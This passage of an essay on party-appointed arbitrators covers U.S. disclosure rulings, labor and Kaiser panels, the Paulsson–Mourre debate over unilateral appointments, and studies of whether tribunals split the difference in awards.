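The code does require arbitrators to disclose any interest or relationship likely to affect their judgment, including earlier appointments in which the same lawyers or claims managers acted for the appointing party. If they are unsure whether something needs disclosing, they should disclose it.

### *Sphere Drake*

Two federal appeals courts have considered what happens when a partisan arbitrator discloses too little. In the earlier case, Sphere Drake, a British company, disowned seven reinsurance policies that its agent had written for All American Life, arguing that the agent had exceeded a limit on the risks it could accept. Six of the policies went to arbitration. All American appointed Robert Mangino, Sphere Drake appointed a retired lawyer named Ronald Jacks, and those two chose Robert Huggins to preside. Huggins reasoned that All American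 had disavowed its own broker, so the policies did not bind All American and could not bind Sphere Drake either. Jacks agreed, and Mangino dissented.

Four years before the arbitration, Jacks had worked on an unrelated matter for Sphere Drake's Bermuda subsidiary and billed about 380 hours. He first told the other arbitrators only that he had "known of Sphere Drake over the years," then mentioned "limited corporate advice" in a letter. The trial court vacated the award for "evident partiality," one of the few grounds the Federal Arbitration Act provides for doing so.

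The appeals court reversed. Easterbrook (2002), in *Sphere Drake Insurance Limited v. All American Life Insurance Company*, wrote that the lower court's ruling seemed to be the first by a federal court since the Act passed in 1925 to vacate an award over the partiality of a party-appointed arbitrator. He reasoned that parties may waive neutrality, and that the more experience arbitrators have in a small industry, the more likely some of them are to be the parties' friends or rivals. A party-appointed arbitrator is evidently partial only if he exceeds the limits in the parties' agreement. Under the ARIAS·U.S. rules of the time, he could talk privately with the party that appointed him until the tribunal took the case under advisement, and after that he had to judge impartially.

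Easterbrook also argued that Jacks's past would not have disqualified him as a federal judge, and that leaving some of it out of a letter did not make it disqualifying. On that reasoning, the award would have stood even if Jacks had been the presiding arbitrator. *Sphere Drake* is weaker authority for allowing partisan arbitrators than its language suggests, because Jacks did not need any leniency as a party appointee. Party appointees who trusted his impartiality had chosen him to preside over more than 25 other tribunals.

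### The 2018 Lloyd's ruling

The ties were much closer in the Second Circuit's *Certain Underwriting Members of Lloyds of London v. Insurance Company* (2018), also cited as *Certain Underwriting Members v. Florida*. Insurance Company of the Americas (ICA) covered workers' compensation claims in the construction industry and bought reinsurance from underwriters at Lloyd's of London. When the underwriters refused a claim, ICA appointed Alex Campos, the president of Vensure, a human resources firm.

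At the arbitrators' first meeting, Campos denied any significant link to ICA, but Vensure and ICA operated from the same suite in an Arizona business park. A former ICA director was finance chief of a firm that advised Vensure. In the summer of 2015, Vensure hired another ICA director, Ricardo Rios, as its finance chief, and Rios testified in the arbitration. That October, the tribunal ruled for ICA and awarded it net damages of $1.5 million.

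The trial court vacated the award and refused to relax the standard for party-appointed arbitrators. The Second Circuit disagreed and sent the case back. It conceded that the findings about Campos were substantial under its usual test, which asks whether a reasonable person would have to conclude that an arbitrator was partial. But it reasoned that party-appointed arbitrators serve as "de facto advocates" and that reinsurers value expertise over strict impartiality. The underwriters therefore had to prove that the undisclosed relationship either violated the contract's requirement of disinterestedness or prejudiced the award. The ICC Dispute Resolution Bulletin (2018) notes that they had to do so by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require.

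Critics objected mainly to how broadly the court wrote. The Legal Intelligencer's *2nd Circ. Issues Problematic Opinion on Role of Party-appointed Arbitrators* (2018) accepted that a special standard might suit arbitrators who were never supposed to be neutral. It objected that the court described party-appointed arbitrators in general as advocates, although most business arbitrations since 2004 have presumed them to be neutral.

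Of the precedents Kajiwara reviewed, *Sunkist* rested on the 1977 code and on AAA rules that no longer apply, while a dispute between poultry growers and a food company involved a contract addendum without a neutrality requirement and a trade custom of partisanship. He thought the court should have asked whether ICA and the underwriters still wanted partisans after writing that all three arbitrators must be disinterested. The court's answer would have had support from the comments in the society's practical guide, according to which the industry generally understands party appointees to be initially predisposed. But the court did not quote them or explain why the guide should count for more than the 2004 code. Kajiwara also found it hard to predict how the new standard would apply, because the court declined to list the relationships that would matter. He expected it to have little effect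 outside reinsurance, or where the parties adopt an institution's rules on impartiality. These objections to the opinion are strong, but they don't settle whether reinsurance companies should be free to have the partisan arbitrators they evidently want.

### Labor boards

In labor arbitration, the partisans may be full-time officials of the parties. Easterbrook gives the example of a union that names the business manager of its local branch while the employer names its vice-president for labor relations. If a worker claims that her dismissal broke the union contract, those two hear the grievance with a neutral arbitrator, and nobody expects either official to be impartial. The federal mediation service's *Code of Professional Responsibility for Arbitrators of Labor-Management Disputes* applies to arbitrators who agree to serve as impartial third parties, so it does not cover the partisans.

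The Railway Labor Act of 1926, which governs labor relations on American railroads and now also airlines, provides for openly partisan decision-makers. Railroads and unions choose equal numbers of members for the National Railroad Adjustment Board, which hears grievances over how to interpret existing agreements, and each side pays its own members. The members first try to decide without a neutral. If they deadlock, they select a referee to sit with them, and if they cannot agree on one, a federal agency, the National Mediation Board, appoints the referee. A railroad and a union may also set up a smaller board with one member from each side and a neutral, and any two of the three can make an award.

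A California court gave the legal rationale for open partisanship in *Painters District Council v. Moen* (1982). The court reasoned, as in the old argument for balance across the panel, that party-appointed arbitrators did not need to be impartial as long as both sides had equal partisan representation.

### Kaiser's party arbitrators

Kaiser's rules are unusual because they give patients a financial reason to waive party arbitrators. Fields (2020) explains in *Ethical standards for neutral and party-appointed arbitrators* that a case goes to three arbitrators, rather than the neutral alone, if either the patient or Kaiser prefers it. If both sides waive party arbitrators in writing, Kaiser pays the neutral's whole fee. Otherwise they share that fee, and each also pays its own appointee. Fields, a retired lawyer for injured plaintiffs, recommends the waiver in small cases. In substantial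 ones he would rather have a party arbitrator to talk to, evidently because he thinks a partisan is then worth the money.

The saving is awkward because, after a waiver, one party pays the neutral's entire fee. The neutral may also have worked for Kaiser before. In *Neaman v. Kaiser Foundation Hospital* (1992), a California court held that a neutral's failure to disclose earlier service as Kaiser's party arbitrator was reason to vacate the award.

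California distinguishes the roles by name. In 1960 its Law Revision Commission observed that the parties' arbitrators often behaved more like advocates and that calling all three "arbitrators" caused confusion, so it proposed the titles "neutral arbitrator" and "party arbitrator." The state's ethics standards for neutral arbitrators do not apply to party arbitrators, and a 1989 ruling held that courts cannot vacate an award for a party arbitrator's bias unless it amounts to corruption. Kaiser's rules bind its party arbitrators to the 2004 code, so Canon X still limits them.

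### Candor and its price

The best argument for declared partisanship is that the presiding arbitrator knows how far to discount each colleague. Suppose an arbitrator defends 95% of the appointing party's sound arguments and 80% of its unsound ones. If the presiding arbitrator knows this and is undecided about an argument, the colleague's support should raise her confidence that it is sound only from 50% to about 54%. If she mistakes the colleague for a neutral who defends 80% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, the same support raises her confidence to 80%. A known partisan's refusal to defend an argument is much more informative than his support, because it lowers the chance that the argument is sound from 50% to 20%.

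Those percentages are invented, and a real presiding arbitrator has to guess the actual ones. Labeling helps less in reinsurance than on a labor board, because a reinsurance appointee might be anything from an open-minded insider to someone who will never vote against the appointing party.

If the partisans cancel each other out, the parties pay two extra fees for the judgment of one person. They also lose the protection against error that a panel of three provides. If each of three judges is right 70% of the time and they err independently, a majority is right about 78% of the time. The vote in *Sphere Drake* fits the pattern of one effective judge, since each appointee sided with the appointing party and Huggins's own theory decided the case. One vote can't show how often this happens, and Schiffer's impression that unconditional loyalists are a minority suggests that some appointees do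 vote against the party that chose them. The presiding arbitrator also usually needs one appointee's vote for a majority, which may affect the result.

The lawyers who use these panels act as if one side's partisan can outweigh the other's. CCBJ's advice to guard the appointment jealously assumes that a good partisan can win a case that a weaker one would lose. That can happen even when each side appoints the same number of arbitrators, and the party with better contacts in a small industry may have an advantage.

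The case for open partisanship also depends on full disclosure of an arbitrator's ties. Everyone knew that ICA had appointed Campos, so the presiding arbitrator could discount his opinions, but had no reason to suspect that one of ICA's witnesses held a senior job at Campos's company and could not adjust for it. The 2018 ruling makes it harder to overturn an award when a partisan arbitrator conceals such a tie.

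## The argument for abolishing one-sided appointments and the replies

Jan Paulsson, a prominent arbitrator, thinks that letting each party appoint its own arbitrator defeats the requirement that all three arbitrators be neutral. He made his case in April 2009 in *Are Unilateral Appointments Defensible?*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, and again a year later in his inaugural lecture as a law professor at the University of Miami. In the lecture he proposed "to forbid, or at least rigorously police" unilateral appointments. He described himself as a minority of one but hoped to be in the majority well before 2060.

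### Paulsson's case

His argument has three premises:

1. Disputants want only a favorable outcome, so a party that can name an arbitrator alone will name whoever seems most likely to help it win.
2. An award owes its authority to both parties' confidence in every arbitrator who made it.
3. No party can have that confidence in someone whom its opponent picked in order to win.

Paulsson concludes that the parties should choose every arbitrator jointly, or leave the choice to a neutral body.

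Paulsson's argument about trust would apply even if party-appointed arbitrators were unbiased. If the shipyard and the shipping line both appointed fair people, each would still have reason to suspect the other's choice. Paulsson believes that many appointees do favor their side, and he points out that the arbitrator appointed by the losing party writes nearly all dissents. But his argument about trust doesn't depend on bias being the cause of those dissents. Because it doesn't depend on whether appointees are biased, it also can't establish that a party-appointed arbitrator is unable to be neutral.

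Defenders of party appointment often say that three arbitrators are better than one and that parties want specialists. Paulsson replied that an institution, or the parties acting together, could just as well appoint three specialists. He also denied that a split decision reassures the loser, who will think that the opponent's bad arbitrator and a gullible presiding arbitrator outvoted a good one. He argued that the loser would see a sole arbitrator's award as more legitimate, provided both sides had an equal say in the selection.

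In the lecture, Paulsson called the problem a "moral hazard." Economists use that term for a change in behavior when someone else bears the cost, as when a driver with theft insurance stops locking the car. Paulsson uses it more broadly, for the temptations that unilateral appointment creates for parties and arbitrators. An arbitrator who favors one side in secret deliberations fits the economists' meaning, because the other side bears the cost. But a party's search for a sympathetic arbitrator before the case begins is selection, which economists treat as a separate problem.

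Paulsson restated his position in the American Bar Association's *International Arbitration Committee Newsletter Regarding Arbitrator Appointments* (2013). He accepted that most tribunals are unanimous but thought that unanimity could conceal bad practices. An unscrupulous arbitrator might trade his vote in one case for a colleague's vote in another where their roles were reversed, and nobody outside the tribunal would find out. He hoped such bargains were rare. He also described a milder fault: an arbitrator with no preference about the outcome is lenient about scheduling with the lawyer who appointed him, perhaps without noticing. He did not estimate how common either practice was.

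### Smit's case

Hans Smit, an emeritus professor at Columbia Law School, reached a similar conclusion by looking at incentives in *The pernicious institution of the party-appointed arbitrator* (2010). He reasoned that a lawyer may even have a duty to appoint whoever is most likely to get the client the best result, whatever the merits. The temptation is greatest when the client's case is weak. The arbitrator wants more work and can get it by delivering a favorable outcome.

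Smit would have banned party-appointed arbitrators unless everyone knew and accepted that they were advocates, as in the reinsurance and labor panels described above. He opposed them most strongly in investment cases, where an award can affect a whole country, and wanted neutral institutions to appoint every arbitrator in those cases. ICSID already appoints the committees that review its tribunals' awards.

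His demanding test for objectivity required arbitrators to be prepared to rule against the party that appointed them exactly as if they were deciding the case alone. In his experience, arbitrators failed this test in most cases, and he included himself. He had once told the lawyer who selected him that he would decide on the merits, but he "could not help feeling influenced" by knowing that the lawyer had judged him the best choice for the client. This is direct testimony of an affiliation effect, and he had no obvious reason to invent it. But it is one man's recollection in an article calling for a ban, and he did not say that the feeling changed his vote.

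### What would replace unilateral appointment

By 2013, Paulsson was asking only for a new default rule. A neutral authority would appoint all three arbitrators unless the parties had agreed on the whole tribunal or expressly provided for unilateral appointments. He said it was a straw man to claim that he wanted to take away the parties' freedom, although his use of "forbid" in his lecture had given critics some reason to claim it.

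Paulsson (2017), in *Shall We Have an Adult Conversation About Legitimacy?*, again described his proposal as only a default, but he now suggested that the parties should not be able to change it until a dispute had arisen. This rule is much stricter, because the usual contract clause giving each side an appointee would have no effect, and either side could refuse to revive it after the dispute began. Paulsson thought a phone call would usually be enough to get agreement. If it was not, he reasoned, the claimant might be glad of the protection.

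Paulsson also proposed several compromises. One is a closed list, where each party chooses its arbitrator from people the institution has already vetted. The Court of Arbitration for Sport uses this system, and its general list had 267 people in 2008. The list screens out unknown partisans but does not stop a party from picking the most sympathetic person on it. Paulsson warned that a badly run list could become the preserve of an in-group. He also suggested letting each side veto the other's nominee once or twice, letting the presiding arbitrator pick the other two, and using blind appointments. Edna Sussman, who edited the American Bar Association newsletter, added a variant in which each side proposes five people and the opponent must choose its arbitrator from those five. A party would then have little reason to propose only partisans, because the opponent could pick the least committed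 of them.

In a comment on Paulsson's 2009 post, Albert Jan van den Berg described a list procedure he had run for about eight years at the Netherlands Arbitration Institute. For a three-member tribunal, each party received the same list of at least nine names, crossed out anyone to whom it had a major objection, and ranked the rest without seeing the other side's answers. According to van den Berg, the two sides' preferences coincided in 70–80% of cases. He did not explain how he measured this, but if the figure is even roughly right, opposing parties often want the same arbitrators when neither can appoint one alone.

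### A prisoner's dilemma

Rogers reports an explanation from the arbitrator Juan Fernández-Armesto for why parties don't simply appoint neutral people if neutral tribunals are so attractive. He compared the choice of arbitrators to a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, the police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess, although both would have done better by staying silent. Likewise, both parties to an arbitration could appoint impartial people, but neither wants to be the only one to do so.

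An example with invented numbers shows when the comparison works. Suppose the shipyard and the shipping line have an evenly balanced dispute, so that each would win 50 times out of 100 before three neutral arbitrators. A partisan arbitrator always votes for the appointing party. If only the yard appoints a partisan, that arbitrator decides the case when the other two disagree, say in 30 cases out of 100. The yard then wins those 30 and half of the other 70, or 65 in all. If both companies appoint partisans, the presiding arbitrator decides alone and each side again wins 50. Finally, suppose that each partisan sets both companies back by the equivalent of five wins each through delay, extra fees and poor reasoning.

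The table gives the resulting scores, with the yard's first.

| | Line appoints a neutral | Line appoints a partisan |
|---|---|---|
| Yard appoints a neutral | 50, 50 | 30, 60 |
| Yard appoints a partisan | 60, 30 | 40, 40 |

If the line appoints a neutral, the yard scores 60 with a partisan and 50 with a neutral. If the line appoints a partisan, the yard scores 40 with a partisan and 30 with a neutral. Either way, the yard is ten points better off with a partisan, and so is the line. Both therefore appoint partisans and score 40, although each would have scored 50 if both had appointed neutrals.

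Without the shared costs the dilemma would disappear, because two partisans would leave each company with the same 50 wins as two neutrals. It also disappears if one side benefits from a worse tribunal. Suppose the line has a weak case and would win 20 times out of 100 before neutrals, but two partisans would confuse matters enough to raise that to 35. After costs the line would score 25, which is still more than 20, so it would turn down any deal to appoint neutrals. This agrees with Smit's view that a weak case increases the temptation.

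Even if two companies both want neutral arbitrators, they would find it hard to enforce a promise to appoint them, because neither can verify that the other's nominee is neutral. They could easily check whether an institution had appointed every arbitrator, as Paulsson proposes, which is a good reason to prefer his remedy to an appeal for better behavior.

### Whether partisans help the side that appoints them

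The main reply to Paulsson's first premise is that a party that wants to win should appoint someone impartial. The arbitrator Alexis Mourre argued this in October 2010 in a Wolters Kluwer post with the same title as Paulsson's, *Are unilateral appointments defensible?* He wrote that well-advised parties know hired guns do them more harm than good. They want someone the other arbitrators will listen to, and an arbitrator's standing depends on showing independent judgment in deliberations. Brower and Rosenberg, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, likewise saw little advantage in one guaranteed vote out of three. Paulsson had conceded part of this in 2009, when he wrote that the other two arbitrators may shut out a partisan and deliberate privately.

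In the example, a lone partisan gained the yard 15 wins. Suppose the presiding arbitrator distrusts the partisan so much that the gain shrinks to three. Against a neutral, the yard then scores 48 with a partisan and 50 with a neutral. Against a partisan, it scores 40 with another partisan and 42 with a neutral. Both companies will then appoint neutrals without any agreement. This happens whenever the gain is smaller than the five points that the yard loses as its share of the cost.

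The gain also depends on how often the other two arbitrators disagree. If they disagreed in fewer than 10 cases out of 100, a guaranteed vote would add fewer than five wins, even if nobody minded the partisanship. Brower and Rosenberg's claim is therefore right for tribunals whose other members nearly always agree, but not in general.

A greater weakness in this reply is that colleagues can only discount partisanship they notice. Rogers mentions arbitrators' stories of tribunal members physically leaning away from a rowdy party appointee during a hearing. An arbitrator who stays calm, concedes minor points and presses hard on the one issue that matters won't get that treatment. Mourre himself accepted that many party-appointed arbitrators favor the appointing party in more or less subtle ways. The loss of influence should get rid of crude partisans but leave the subtle ones, who are harder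 for the opponent to counter.

Mourre and Smit also disagreed about how lawyers choose arbitrators. Mourre thought they valued a reputation for impartiality more than a willingness to support their client, while Smit thought they put their duty to the client first. Both could be right if a sympathetic arbitrator needs a reputation for impartiality to be useful.

According to Rogers, defenders add that an openly partisan arbitrator loses the chance to preside and perhaps also appointments from other arbitrators when those arbitrators act as counsel. This deterrent works only if other practitioners learn of the partisanship. In the American Bar Association newsletter, Paulsson accepted that this happens among leading practitioners who know each other well but called it unrealistic to expect in ordinary cases.

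### Where an award gets its authority

Other critics disputed the idea that an award's authority depends on both parties trusting every arbitrator. Schneider (2011), in *Forbidding unilateral appointments of arbitrators*, suggested that parties mainly want to know that someone besides the neutral presiding arbitrator has some sympathy for them. Schneider, who was president of ASA, the Swiss arbitration association, called this person "a friend (not an agent!)" who might tell a party an unpleasant truth but would make sure it hurt no more than necessary.

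He insisted that this sympathy should not affect the arbitrator's impartiality. That may be possible if the friend only makes sure the tribunal understands the party's arguments, but it is much harder if the friend would also like the party to win. Schneider asked at what point affinity becomes a problem and left his readers to debate the question.

Mourre thought that trust in arbitration was a collective trust in the system, not the sum of each party's trust in its own appointee, and that the parties' sense of closeness and control helped to sustain it. Sussman reports that Paulsson and van den Berg had at first persuaded V. V. Veeder, but by 2013 he considered party appointment the keystone of international arbitration and was wary of giving up an old tradition without good cause. Brower and Rosenberg added that a losing party may be less likely to challenge an award if it helped to create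 the tribunal.

These are claims about how people react, so reasoning alone can't settle them. The shipping line's own appointee may reassure it while the yard's alarms it, and the argument depends on which feeling is stronger. Sussman wondered whether suspicion of the other side's appointee had contributed to a rise in challenges to arbitrators. Rogers objects that the defenders rely almost entirely on the parties' confidence. A procedure can be popular with its users and still be biased, and others may have good reason to care whether a tribunal is fair, particularly when it rules on a government's conduct.

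Brower and Rosenberg also appealed to consent. To answer Paulsson's claim that parties have no right to name an arbitrator, they cited treaties going back to 1794, the UNCITRAL Model Law, and all of today's major international arbitration rules. These sources show that parties have long had a legally recognized power to appoint, but not that the power is wise or should apply when a contract is silent. If two companies knowingly agree to unilateral appointments, their consent is a strong reason to respect that choice. Paulsson's 2013 proposal would have done so, but his 2017 proposal would respect such an agreement only if the companies made it after a dispute had arisen.

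### Whether a party can trust its opponent's choice

Brower and Rosenberg accused Paulsson and van den Berg of presuming that party-appointed arbitrators act in bad faith. In their view, an arbitrator who dissents in favor of the appointing party probably just shares its outlook, because the party's lawyers researched the arbitrator's views before the appointment.

Brower and Rosenberg's explanation is a good defense of the arbitrator's honesty, but it also describes the selection effect, so it won't reassure the opponent. If the yard's lawyers have read everything Costa wrote about bad-weather clauses and appointed someone who holds the opposite view, the line faces a vote that its arguments may never change. The explanation therefore supports Paulsson's claim that parties appoint to win, even though it clears the appointees of misconduct.

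In his 2017 speech, Paulsson cited a dissent by a prominent Miami lawyer who was sitting as a party appointee in his first ICSID case. The lawyer wrote that appointment by a party creates "an unnecessary barrier to pure objectivity". He had worked hard to neutralize this and was sure his fellow appointee had too, but he thought that only the presiding arbitrator was free of an inherent conflict. He recommended that ICSID consider a ban. The lawyer and Smit both reported feeling this difficulty themselves as arbitrators. Mourre, on the other side, was confident that experienced and reputable arbitrators do judge independently, but the only evidence he gave was that their reputations would suffer if they didn't.

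### Whether institutions would choose better

If the parties don't appoint the arbitrators, somebody else must, and the defenders' strongest arguments concern who that would be. Mourre argued in his Wolters Kluwer post that Paulsson had only moved the problem of bias from the arbitrators to the institutions. Paulsson himself had said that few institutions could credibly claim legitimacy, and Mourre pointed out that no regulator exists to close the others down. He feared that arbitrators would start looking to institutions rather than the people who use arbitration, and might become public servants or, worse, politicians.

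Brower and Rosenberg had the same worry about closed lists. To get on one, an arbitrator would need good connections with the institution or with governments, which would keep newcomers out. They also doubted that any institution could judge how much a particular party would trust a particular arbitrator.

An arbitrator who depends on an institution for work still wants to be reappointed, but his incentive is to please the institution rather than a party. That gives him no reason to favor the shipyard over the shipping line unless the institution itself favors one of them, perhaps because shipyards bring it more cases. This is an improvement if the institution is sound, but otherwise its bias could affect all three arbitrators at once, and the losing party would have nobody on the tribunal to resist it.

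A party that distrusts the appointing institution may want to choose one arbitrator itself, to reduce the risk of a "runaway tribunal" whose award it cannot appeal. Paulsson admits that he has no answer to this argument, which he calls his Kryptonite. He proposes that institutions earn more trust and, in the meantime, involve the parties more in the selection. His case for a new default therefore depends on the quality of the institution that would make the appointments.

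Mourre would let the market decide. Arbitration already offers everything from full party control to full institutional control, and he expected the most efficient system to win. The prisoner's dilemma gives a reason to doubt this, since both companies in the example freely choose partisans and end up worse off. But most parties sign their arbitration clauses before any dispute and could agree then to leave all appointments to an institution. Many don't, perhaps because they value the power to appoint, though Paulsson suspects that ignorance is a bigger reason.

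### Rogers's devil's advocate

Rogers sides with neither camp. She argues that every decision-maker has cognitive biases and that abolishing party-appointed arbitrators would not remove them, so the useful task is to decide which biases are legitimate and keep them in check. She is also the founder and chief executive of Arbitrator Intelligence, which provides data about arbitrators. The company presumably benefits if parties keep choosing their own arbitrators, though that doesn't make her argument wrong.

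Rogers's main concern is groupthink, in which strong norms of consensus and civility lead a group to overlook obvious alternatives. One remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to challenge whatever consensus is forming. Rogers thinks a party-appointed arbitrator can do this job. The appointee would test the majority's reasoning, make the tribunal more representative and counterbalance the other side's appointee.

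The role has limits. Rogers distinguishes these ordinary leanings from conflicts of interest, which can still disqualify an arbitrator, and she wants more specific duties of impartiality to define improper conduct. Her analogy also suggests that an arbitrator, like a devil's advocate, should be able to press an objection as hard as possible and then vote against it if the answer is convincing. One who will vote for the yard regardless does not check anyone's thinking, but he can still be useful if he points to a contract term that the others missed, because they can read it for themselves.

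In the remedy for groupthink that Rogers describes, members take turns raising objections, and a tribunal appointed entirely by an institution could do the same. Party appointment gives an arbitrator a stronger motive to object, but only to conclusions that hurt the appointing party. The yard's appointee has no reason to question a hasty consensus in the yard's favor.

For this reason her scheme needs an appointee on each side. Suppose that a tribunal settles too quickly on the wrong result in 20 disputes out of 100, half the time for the yard and half for the line. Suppose also that each appointee challenges only the mistakes that hurt his side, and that a determined objector can correct half of those he challenges. With an appointee on each side, 10 mistakes remain, five in each direction. With only the yard's appointee, 15 remain, of which 10 favor the yard and five favor the line. The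 lone objector makes the tribunal more accurate, since all 20 mistakes would remain without him, but less neutral.

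## The presiding arbitrator and the question of compromise awards

If the two appointees on a tribunal counterbalance each other, as Rogers expects, the presiding arbitrator, or chair, in effect decides the case, and the award is about as neutral as she is. Critics of arbitration have long suspected instead that the appointees pull the award toward the middle, so that each side gets roughly half of what it wanted, whatever the merits. American lawyers call this "splitting the baby," after King Solomon's threat to cut a child in two. The appointees' influence on the award depends first on whether the chair needs one of their votes.

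### Two voting rules

The UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules and the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Arbitration Rules 2012* (2012) require a majority for every award and let the chair decide alone only on procedure. Under the *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026) of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), in force since June 1, the chair instead makes the award alone if there is no majority. Earlier editions had the same rule, which matters to many disputes, since ICC (2026) counted 881 new cases under its rules in 2025.

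National laws also differ on whether the chair can break a deadlock. Stippl and Öhlberger (2008), in *Rendering of the Award by Multipartite Arbitral Tribunals*, list England, Sweden and Switzerland among the countries that allow it. The drafters of the UNCITRAL Model Law considered giving the chair a casting vote but left it out, partly because the parties could always agree to one themselves. If the parties haven't done so, the arbitrators must keep deliberating until two of them agree, or issue no award. In Austria, which copied the Model Law on this point, a tribunal that stays deadlocked has to end the case unless the parties authorize the chair to decide.

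Chairs seldom use the power to decide alone. Stippl and Öhlberger cite a guide to the Model Law, which Howard Holtzmann co-wrote, for the claim that ICC chairs used it only twice between the 1920s and the 1980s. The power may still affect the bargaining in cases where nobody invokes it, because an appointee who knows that the chair can decide without him can't trade his vote for concessions.

### Bargaining for a second vote

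Suppose the shipyard claims $120 million from the shipping line. The yard's appointee wants to award $80 million, the line's appointee wants $20 million, and the chair thinks $60 million is right. If she may decide alone, the award is $60 million whatever the appointees prefer, because neither can offer her an outcome she likes better.

If the presiding arbitrator needs a majority, she has to win over one of the party appointees. The yard's appointee is $20 million away from her figure and the line's is $40 million away, so she can concede less by bargaining with the yard's, and the award will fall between $60 million and $80 million. She has no reason to move toward $50 million, the midpoint between the two appointees, because that would take her further from the yard's appointee.

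We can calculate exact figures if we also assume that each appointee will refuse to sign unless the award moves at least halfway from the chair's figure to his own. The chair then joins the appointee who requires the smaller move. The table shows three versions of the case, in millions of dollars.

| Yard's appointee wants | Line's appointee wants | Chair wants | Award if the chair may decide alone | Award if a majority is needed | Midpoint between appointees |
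|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| 120 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 70 |

In the last row, the yard's appointee insists on the full claim. The chair would have to concede too much to join him, so the chair forms a majority with the line's appointee, and the yard gets $30 million less than it would have got with a more moderate arbitrator. If tribunals simply split the difference between the appointees, his insistence would have raised the award by $20 million. A party that expects majority bargaining should therefore appoint someone only somewhat more sympathetic than the chair is likely to be. This supports the view of Mourre and of Brower and Rosenberg that hired guns are a poor investment, though it gives no reason to appoint a neutral.

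The majority requirement can also magnify the chair's own leaning. With the original appointees, a chair who favors $51 million joins the yard's appointee at $65.5 million, while one who favors $49 million joins the line's at $34.5 million. A $2 million difference in the chair's opinion produces a $31 million difference in the award.

This assumes that both appointees are stubborn. A shrewd appointee for the line would expect an award of $70 million and offer to sign at $60 million, which the chair would accept. The yard's appointee also has reason to give way, because a deadlock with no award leaves the yard unpaid, at least for now. If either appointee reasons this way, the chair gets her own figure under both voting rules.

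The chair also gets her way more easily on questions with a yes-or-no answer. Yves Derains, in *The Arbitrator's Deliberation*, observes that when both appointees are partial, a different majority forms on each claim. The chair votes with the yard's appointee on the claims she accepts and with the line's on the claims she rejects, so she never has to compromise. Derains, a former secretary general of the ICC's arbitration court, thinks tribunals with two partial appointees are quite rare. Stippl and Öhlberger report that experienced chairs divide up the issues so that each can get a majority. They find that real deadlocks arise especially over the amount of damages, interest and costs, on which three people can easily have three different answers.

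The legal scholar Michael Reisman was more pessimistic. He wrote that compromise is "almost forced upon a chairman" whose two colleagues are party-appointed, according to *Challenging the "Splitting the Baby" Myth in International Arbitration* (Weber, Pascuzzo and colleagues, 2014). The example supports his claim only where the dispute is about a sum of money, the chair needs a second vote, and both colleagues refuse to change their positions. Even then, the chair compromises with one appointee against the other.

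### How often awards land in the middle

Weber and colleagues cite a RAND survey in which 71% of corporate counsel thought that tribunals split the difference, although those who used arbitration most tended to disagree. In a 2012 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case, respondents said this had happened in 17% of their arbitrations, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Anti Arbitration and the Survey Says* (2012). Weber and colleagues report a figure of only 5% from arbitrators, who may know better what happened in the deliberations but do not want to admit to splitting the difference.

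To test whether arbitrators favor compromise awards, researchers have measured how much of the sum claimed was awarded. The best-known study, by Stephanie Keer and Richard Naimark in 2001, used 54 international awards from AAA cases. *Busting Arbitration Myths* (Drahozal, 2008) reports that claimants in the study received on average 50.53% of what they demanded, with a median of 46.66%. The average was close to half even though most of the awards were not compromises, since 17 claimants got nothing and 19 got everything. The other 18 awards were spread widely, between 10% and 90% of the claim.

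If tribunals never compromised and each side won about equally often, the average award would be near half the amount claimed. Ten cases with five complete victories for each side average 50%, and so do ten cases in which the tribunal cut every claim in half. One can distinguish these cases only by looking at the distribution of awards, and Keer and Naimark's distribution has peaks at the two ends.

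Larger studies found much the same:

- In 4,233 domestic awards that the AAA reviewed in 1992, about 10% fell roughly midway between the parties' positions. The other percentages that Weber and colleagues give for this study are hard to reconcile, since they have tribunals fully accepting the claim in 40% to 60% of cases but awarding at least 80% of it in only 25%.
- In 4,479 domestic awards reviewed in 2000, about 42% of claimants got no more than a fifth of the claim and 30% got more than four-fifths. The remaining 28% or so were in between.
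- In a 2007 study of international awards, 31% of claimants got no more than a fifth, 41% got more than four-fifths, and only 7% got between 41% and 60%. Drahozal gives the sample as 111 awards.
- In a 2018 study by AAA-ICDR, the AAA together with its international division, 5.5% of awards between businesses fell in the midrange.

The AAA has an interest in these results because it sells arbitration services, and the belief that arbitrators split the difference puts customers off. The 2018 study also describes all the other awards as clearly in favor of one party. If its midrange was the same as in 2007, a claimant who received 39% of the claim would count as a clear loser. However, Greenbaum (2015), in *Putting the Baby to Rest*, also found few compromises in a random sample of more than 400 commercial awards. They were somewhat more common in disputes between companies than when one party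 was a consumer, and three-member tribunals mostly hear disputes between companies.

The main study of investment cases is Daphna Kapeliuk's from 2010, which covered 131 ICSID cases. As summarized in *Does an Arbitrator's Background Influence the Outcome of an Investor-State Arbitration?* (Polanco Lazo and Desilvestro, 2018), it found that arbitrators who sat repeatedly showed no tendency to split the difference, and that when they presided, they were less averse to extreme outcomes than party appointees were. These results count against Judge Posner's theory, quoted by Drahozal, that arbitrators give each side a partial victory to stay acceptable to both. Chairs have the most to gain from being acceptable to both sides, yet in Kapeliuk's cases they were more willing than party appointees to let one side win outright. *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind*, by Franck, van Aaken and colleagues, also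 reports evidence against splitting the difference, from experiments with international arbitrators.

So the crude version of the suspicion is probably wrong. It is harder to tell whether arbitrators bargain, and we can't tell from these percentages, because a tribunal may reach an award in the middle without bargaining. In a 1961 study of American awards, Soia Mentschikoff found that half were partial victories, which she attributed to arbitrators striking out particular items of damage that the facts or the law did not support. Claimants also inflate their demands. If the yard lost $60 million and asked for $120 million, a tribunal that correctly awarded $60 million would appear to have split the difference.

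Lopsided awards don't rule out bargaining either. Drahozal notes that arbitrators could decide one case entirely for one party and the next entirely for its opponent. In the shipyard example, bargaining for a majority produced awards of $70 million, $25 million and $40 million, or about 58%, 21% and 33% of the claim. Two of the three would count as evidence against compromise, though the chair made concessions in all three. The studies' figures also don't separate three-member tribunals from sole arbitrators, who have nobody to bargain with.

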